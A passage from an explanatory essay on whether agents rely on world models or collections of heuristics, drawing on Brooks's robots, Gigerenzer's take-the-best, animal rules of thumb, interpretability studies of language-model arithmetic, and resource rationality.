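This explains well why the fields disagree, but some of their disagreements are about facts rather than convenience. Hallgren says that the cognitive scientist's description predicts purely reactive behaviour, with no learning from experience. In 2016 Romain Boisseau and colleagues found that slime moulds gradually stop avoiding a harmless bitter substance after repeated contact, which counts against that prediction whatever one's purpose. Similarly, rotating the activity in the fruit fly's ring of neurons turns the fly whether or not one calls the ring a model.

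### Agreement through borrowing

Another problem with the common models is that the fields they bring together have borrowed from one another. Soar grew out of work by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon on how people solve puzzles, and John Anderson built ACT-R to explain psychological experiments. A model that summarises such programs will resemble human psychology whether or not intelligence requires that design. Sutton's model has a similar history, since he and Andrew Barto drew on theories of animal conditioning when they developed reinforcement learning. Neuroscientists, in turn, took the idea of an internal model from control engineering.

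In temporal-difference learning, one of the methods Sutton and Barto developed, an agent adjusts its predictions using the difference between what it expected and what happened. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much like this error signal. The neurons respond to unexpected juice, but after training they respond instead to the cue that predicts it, and their activity drops if the juice fails to arrive. The algorithm was based partly on animal behaviour but not on recordings of these neurons, so the match was independent evidence about the brain.

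The workspace finding is harder to classify. Nobody copied the J-space from neuroscience, but the researchers knew what they were looking for. As with written reasoning, the models may also have learned some of the organisation of human thought from human text. The Platonic representation hypothesis has a related problem, because people take the photographs and write the captions. One way to separate the explanations would be to look for a workspace in a network that learned without human examples, such as one that learned chess through self-play. The search would use the moves the network might make in place of the words a language model might output.

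## The case that real agents are collections of unlike heuristics

Borrowing may also explain why a model, a search and a goal seemed the natural parts of an agent. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) argued that computer design had strongly influenced how researchers think about thought, and that intelligence in living things is completely different. A conventional computer has a central processor that works on data in a central memory, and many AI researchers had given their agents a similar layout. If Brooks was right, real agents need not share any design. Each could be a collection of heuristics, rules that take little computation, work in a limited range of situations and ignore part of the available information.

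### Robots without a centre

Brooks built his robots from layers that run in parallel, each connecting sensors directly to action. In the simplest case, one layer avoids obstacles, another makes the robot wander, and a third makes it explore. Brooks (1991) reported in *Intelligence Without Representation* that robots of this kind worked unsupervised in ordinary offices.

The robot Herbert collected empty drinks cans. A can-finding behaviour drove the robot until its arm was in front of a can, but sent no message to the arm. The arm had its own rule and started reaching whenever the wheels stopped turning. An observer could say that Herbert wanted the can, but nothing inside it stored that goal.

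The historical review *Intelligence without Representation* quotes Brooks's reply to critics who thought he rejected representation altogether. He said that he rejected explicit goals and the traditional schemes for representing knowledge, but that a robot could have "representations which are partial models of the world". His position is therefore closer to the evidence from bacteria and fruit flies than its reputation suggests.

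Herbert shows that a useful robot can work without a central model. But an engineer chose that design, so Herbert is weak evidence about what evolution or training produces, just as an engineered planner would be. Giving Herbert a different job would probably also have required new layers.

### Choosing by one reason

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer makes a similar case about people. In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) criticised models of inference that assume the mind has unlimited time, knowledge and computing power. Gigerenzer proposes instead that the mind has an adaptive toolbox of heuristics, each suited to a particular kind of problem.

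The best-known tool is take-the-best, a rule for guessing which of two options scores higher on an unknown quantity, for example which of two cities has more inhabitants. It tries cues, such as whether a city has a university, starting with the most valid. Gigerenzer et al. (2008) define a cue's validity as R/(R + W), where R and W are the numbers of right and wrong guesses from using that cue alone, counting only pairs in which one option has the cue and the other lacks it.

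In the 1996 study of German cities, hosting trade fairs had a validity of 0.91, having a football team in the top division 0.87, having an intercity railway station 0.78, being a state capital 0.77 and having a university 0.71. Suppose neither of two cities hosts trade fairs. City A has a top-division team but none of the other features, while city B has no such team but is a state capital with an intercity station and a university. Take-the-best finds no difference on trade fairs, so it checks football next, chooses A and stops. It never uses the three cues that favour B, although someone who counted cues would choose B by three to one.

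When Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated people with incomplete knowledge of the cities, take-the-best did about as well as multiple regression, a standard statistical method that finds the best weight for every cue. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein extended the comparison to 20 data sets, fitting each method to half the cases and testing it on the other half. On the cases used for fitting, regression was right 77 per cent of the time and take-the-best 75 per cent. On new cases, regression fell to 68 per cent and take-the-best to 71. Take-the-best used an average of 2.4 cues, compared with 7.7 for regression.

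### Why ignoring information can help

Gigerenzer and Brighton explain such results in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009) through bias and variance. The expected squared error of an estimate is its squared bias plus its variance, meaning how much the estimate changes between samples.

Suppose the corridor takes the delivery robot 100 seconds on average in the morning and 104 in the afternoon, and single trips vary with a standard deviation of 12 seconds. The robot has timed four trips of each kind. If it estimates the two averages separately, each estimate has no bias and a variance of 144/4 = 36. If it pools all eight trips, the variance halves to 18, but the estimate is off by 2 seconds on average, which adds a squared bias of 4. The expected squared error is then 22 instead of 36, so the robot predicts better when it ignores the time of day, even though the time of day affects how long trips take.

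The pooled estimate loses its advantage at 18 trips of each kind, where the two methods have equal error. After 100 trips of each kind, the separate estimates have an error of 1.44 and the pooled one has an error of 4.72.

However, the robot could also use the time of day cautiously. With four trips of each kind, it does best if it moves each estimate a little under a fifth of the way from the pooled average to the separate one, which lowers the error to about 21.3. Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love generalised this in 2018. They showed that Bayesian regression turns into take-the-best when its prior assumptions are infinitely strong, and that ordinary regression is the opposite extreme. In all their simulations, the models that predicted best were between the two extremes and used every cue but discounted it.

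The original comparisons show that take-the-best beats a method that overfits small samples, but they don't show that discarding information beats using it well. An ideal reasoner with suitable priors would do at least as well as take-the-best if it could do the calculation.

Some of the calculation in take-the-best is also hidden, because someone has to work out the order of the cues, as Peter Juslin and Magnus Persson pointed out in 2002. With 83 cities there are 3,403 pairs, so checking nine cues on every pair takes 30,627 comparisons. Evolution, teaching or a rough guess at the order could reduce this work for any one person.

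An agent with many heuristics also needs a way to choose among them. Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto found in 2006 that people learn this from feedback. Their participants moved towards take-the-best when it worked better, and towards weighing all the cues when that worked better. But to learn this way, an agent has to compare the success of different heuristics on a common scale, which resembles the value function in Richard Sutton's common model. An agent could therefore have an untidy set of heuristics and a fairly standard mechanism for choosing among them.

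### Rules of thumb in animals

Many animals appear to use simple rules. *Homo Heuristicus* (Brighton and Gigerenzer, 2012) gives the example of a player who catches a ball by attending only to the angle of gaze, without calculating where the ball will land. Bats, birds and dragonflies similarly keep a constant angle between themselves and their prey, and dogs do the same when chasing a Frisbee.

The most persuasive cases are experiments in which changing the setting makes the rule fail. An Australian mud wasp builds a curved mud funnel over its burrow entrance. In 1978 Andrew Smith made a hole in the neck of a finished funnel, and the wasp built a second funnel on top of the first. A hole in a mud surface apparently sets off the whole building sequence, whatever is already there. This works in nature because the only such hole is usually the burrow entrance.

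In 1983 Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported that males of an Australian jewel beetle species were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. Like the females, the bottles were large, brown and shiny, with small bumps. When Gwynne and Rentz set out bottles themselves, males soon flew to them. The rule "approach large, brown, shiny things" presumably worked well while nothing else in the desert fitted it.

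One often-repeated story of this kind is unreliable. In it, a digger wasp drags a cricket to its burrow, then goes inside to inspect the burrow. If someone moves the cricket a few centimetres, the wasp drags it back and inspects the burrow again, supposedly without end. Fred Keijzer traced the story's history in 2013 and found that many wasps in the original and later observations stopped repeating the routine after a few trials.

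A failure in a strange setting also doesn't show that an animal lacks a model. Desert ants walk home in a nearly straight line after a winding search for food. In 2006 Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf let ants walk 10 metres to food, then glued stilts to the legs of some and shortened the legs of others. On the way home, the ants on stilts walked about 15 metres before searching for the nest, and those with shortened legs walked less than 6 metres. When ants later walked both out and back on their altered legs, they judged the distance correctly.

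These ants fail because their internal measure of distance depends on the length of their stride, and the experimenters changed that length between the two journeys. The fruit fly's ring of neurons could go wrong in the same way if its calibration changed. The wasp's second funnel is better evidence that an animal is following a rule without a model, because a wasp that kept track of the funnel would have had no reason to build another.

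Closer study has also shown that some animals use more complex processes than the simple rule suggested. In 2015 Matteo Mischiati and colleagues tracked the heads and bodies of hunting dragonflies. The dragonflies turned their heads to keep the prey in view, too early to be reacting to what their eyes had seen. They must have been predicting how their own manoeuvres and the prey's motion would shift the image. A constant angle may describe much of the flight path, but it is only an as-if description of how the dragonfly produces it. House-hunting ants are a counterexample to take-the-best. Nigel Franks and colleagues reported in 2003 that colonies choosing between nest sites appear to weigh all the attributes together.

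### Arithmetic from many small detectors

In trained networks, researchers can look for the rules directly. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how four language models, the largest of which was Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =" when they must answer immediately. It concluded that the models used neither a general algorithm nor a memorised table.

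Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) in each of the middle and later layers were enough to reproduce most of the arithmetic in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One becomes active for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the probability of every number in that range. Others respond to even numbers, to a particular remainder or to a pattern of digits. When the answer is 158, no single neuron identifies it, but more neurons raise its probability than that of any other number. They call this a "bag of heuristics", and could assign 91 per cent of the important neurons to one of the types of heuristic they defined.

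Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on problems that fitted that type's pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, a larger fall than on other problems. Switching off a few neurons from every type relevant to a particular problem was much more damaging. Problems the model got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons than those it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer less total support.

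Nikankin and colleagues chose the types of pattern by eye, so they could easily have missed a mechanism that didn't look like any of those types. The models also treated numbers such as 226 as single tokens, which makes digit-by-digit methods awkward to use.

### What later work found

Later studies, also mostly of fairly small models, changed this picture without settling it. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) discusses how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the sum at around 92. Another uses only the final digits to determine that the sum ends in 5. Neither reliably adds on its own, but if the estimate is within about four of the true sum, 95 is the only number that fits both.

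In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a more general mechanism in Llama 3.1, a close relative of one of the models that Nikankin and colleagues studied. They asked it questions such as which month is six months after August. The model adds 6 to 8, the number for August, to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months as a circle when it reads them, like the hours on a clock, and the obvious method would be to move six places round that circle from August.

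The same 28 neurons in one layer handle months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. They fall into clusters, each tracking the sum in cycles of a different length, such as 2, 5 or 10. The cycle of 5 cannot distinguish 14 from 4, 9 or 19, but a cycle of 20 can. When Feucht and colleagues transferred the internal result of "6 + 8 =" into an unrelated question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they transferred results from month questions the model had answered wrongly into plain sums, the correct sum came out in 63 per cent of cases, so the model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month.

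A cluster that tracks whether a sum is odd or even closely resembles one of Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics. Whether to call the whole set an algorithm or a well-organised bag of heuristics is partly a choice of words. But the clusters are in fact reused across topics, and an unrelated set of rules for each topic would not have produced that reuse. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) found similar reuse in three Llama 3 models, where a core group of heuristic neurons handled equations, word problems and computer code.

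Newer models vary in how they add. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers. People learn to add from the right so that they know what to carry, but a language model writes the leftmost digit first. The first digit of 123 + 392 + 136, for example, depends on the carry from the last two columns. Those columns add up to 151, or 1.51 hundreds, so the carry is 1. Wen and colleagues found that the model's activations track this quantity on a continuous scale, and that errors occur mostly when it is close to a whole number. If the true value is 0.98, a slight overestimate can make the model carry 1 instead of 0. The model uses one rough estimate for every sum, rather than a collection of narrow detectors or the school algorithm.

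In *Beyond the Readout* (2026), Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues gave Gemma 4 additions and subtractions as text and as pictures. The model represented the results in different directions in the two formats, but rotating and rescaling one set of directions recovered 91 per cent of the effect of the other. Part of this representation hardly affects the digit the model is about to write. When the researchers changed that part to represent another number with the same first digit, the model wrote the first digit as before and then switched to the new number's second digit 78 per cent of the time. So the model works out the result before writing it, and has a common representation of it for both formats. The experiments don't show how the model works out the result, and it could still use many unlike heuristics to do so.

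Language models seem to compare measurements in a less orderly way. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models on questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is longer. The models' preferences followed two cues, which side had the bigger number and which had the bigger unit, whereas an exact method would convert both lengths to the same unit. Accuracy dropped sharply when the two lengths were similar.

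For metric lengths in one Qwen3 model, the two cues alone accounted for 82 per cent of the variation in preferences, compared with 69 per cent for the true difference in length. In close cases, the cues accounted for 76 per cent and the true difference for 2 per cent. This larger gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because the true difference hardly varies among close cases and so cannot explain much. But changing the internal representation of either cue also shifted the model's answers, which is better evidence that the model uses them.

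*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reviews this work and concludes that there is still no unified account of how language models do arithmetic. Most of these experiments also make the model answer without writing out its working. A reasoning model that does write out its working can follow the method taught in school, even if a mixture of mechanisms produces each step.

### The best use of limited computation

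The main reply on behalf of idealised theory is that heuristics are what an ideal theory should predict once thinking has a price. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths call this resource rationality. In their 2020 statement of it, the best procedure h for an agent is roughly the one that maximises

E[u(h)] − E[c(h)],

where u(h) is the value of the outcome, c(h) is the cost of the time and computation that h uses, and h ranges over the procedures that the agent's brain or computer can run. This is close to bounded optimality, but it states the cost separately.

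Suppose the delivery robot can choose a route by a rule that takes one second and succeeds 90 per cent of the time, or by a calculation that takes six seconds and succeeds 93 per cent of the time. It starts a new delivery as soon as it finishes the last. If the driving takes 100 seconds, the rule produces about 32.1 successful deliveries an hour and the calculation 31.6. If the driving takes 300 seconds, the rule produces 10.8 and the calculation 10.9. The calculation becomes the better procedure when the driving takes more than about 149 seconds, because the extra five seconds are then a small enough share of each delivery.

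One objection is that a theorist who can decide afterwards how much effort looking or thinking takes can make any behaviour look optimal. If a robot takes the corridor even though the door in front of it is open, the theorist could say that looking at the door takes more effort than the parcel is worth. This would be as empty as assigning a utility of 1 to whatever history occurred. Lieder and Griffiths invite this objection by advising researchers to revise their assumptions about the agent's limits when a prediction fails.

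The objection doesn't apply to the robot, because anyone can time the drive and predict the switch at 149 seconds without first seeing what the robot does. Lieder, Griffiths and two colleagues published a comparable test on people in 2018. When people estimate a quantity by adjusting a starting number, they usually stop too soon. The theory predicts that they will adjust less when taking time is penalised more heavily, and more when errors are. The experimenters varied both penalties, and the participants' bias changed in the predicted directions.

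The theory has also predicted which heuristics people use. In 2017 Lieder, Paul Krueger and Griffiths had a computer search for the best ways to choose between gambles when every piece of information has a price. It rediscovered take-the-best for certain conditions, and found a new rule that combines take-the-best with stopping at the first option that is good enough. People in their experiment used both.

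These results answer the objection where experimenters set the costs in time or money. The theory is much weaker when it relies on mental effort or brain limits that nobody has measured separately. Even where it succeeds, it gives the two approaches only a shared standard of success. Under the same objective, one procedure is best for short drives and another for long ones, so an agent that met the objective perfectly across many tasks might well contain a toolbox of different procedures.

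### Why the regret theorems still hold

A bag of heuristics is compatible with the theorems that competent agents must encode a world model, because those theorems constrain what an agent's choices reveal and leave open what produces them. Suppose a robot in the 100-room building chooses its route only by combining three rough rules, none of which contains a floor plan. One favours turns towards the destination, one avoids certain dead ends and one avoids doors people often lock. If the combination does nearly as well as possible on a wide enough range of goals, including the either-or goals in the proofs, an experimenter can recover the building's transition probabilities from the robot's choices.

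This robot differs from one with a map in how an alteration affects it. Weakening its rule about dead ends changes only the choices where that rule made the difference, unlike erasing a corridor from the planner's map. Similarly, switching off one type of arithmetic neuron mainly affected the problems that matched its pattern. The bag of rules therefore qualifies as encoded information, even though no single working part of it is a world model.

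The animals' failures are compatible with the theorems too. A wasp that builds a second funnel has high regret on repairing funnels, so none of them implies that the wasp encodes what a repair would achieve.

Queloz and Beckmann warn against the opposite mistake, which they call the heuristic exclusion fallacy. Someone commits it by finding a heuristic in a network and concluding that nothing sound produced the answer. When a network adds 36 and 59, for example, it combines two unsound methods into a sound one. They also cite a new analysis of the taxi network whose reconstructed street map contained impossible streets. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas recovered an accurate map of Manhattan from that network's activations and traced the network's errors to a different part, which locates the taxi on the map. On long trips and forced detours, the location signal became too weak, and the network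 acted as though the taxi were at the wrong intersection. If this analysis is right, the network had learned the structure that connects its routes, but its method of tracking the taxi's position failed to generalise.

### Whether variety and size produce general algorithms

Small networks sometimes do replace memorised answers with an algorithm. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues described networks that memorised a table of sums, which wrapped around like hours on a clock, and much later in training suddenly became accurate on sums they had never seen. Neel Nanda and others examined one such network and found that it adds numbers as angles on a circle, a method Llama does not use for months. On a 12-hour clock, 8 is an angle of 240 degrees and 6 is 180. They add up to 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock.

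That network had only one task, saw the same examples thousands of times, and trained under a penalty on large weights that favours compact solutions. A language model learns arithmetic alongside many other things, and its training may push it much less strongly towards a single method. In the only model that Nikankin and colleagues followed through training, the heuristics accumulated gradually and no algorithm replaced them.

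Varied training does seem to help networks learn general methods. In 2023, Allan Raventós and colleagues trained transformers to predict points on a line or plane from a few examples. When training included only a limited number of lines, the networks behaved as though every new problem had to be one of those. With enough variety, they behaved as though they used a general statistical method that also worked for new lines. This is evidence only about behaviour, but the 28 neurons that Llama reuses for months, weekdays and hours suggest that something similar can happen inside a network.

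The evidence on model size is weaker. Nikankin and colleagues found the same kind of heuristics in models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Sasaki and colleagues found that accuracy dropped at similar lengths in models with 4 to 32 billion. A larger network has more room for both a general mechanism and special cases, and it can keep both. Even in GPT-2, a much smaller model, researchers cited by Queloz and Beckmann ran twenty searches for the circuit behind one ability and found several circuits that overlapped very little, each sufficient by itself.

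People also mix heuristics and algorithms, rather than simply progressing from one to the other. Robert Siegler's studies of children's arithmetic in the 1980s showed that the same child may count, recall the answer or break the sum into easier parts at different times. Counting is the general algorithm, but children rely on it less with practice because they learn the answers to common sums. They go back to counting when a sum is unfamiliar.
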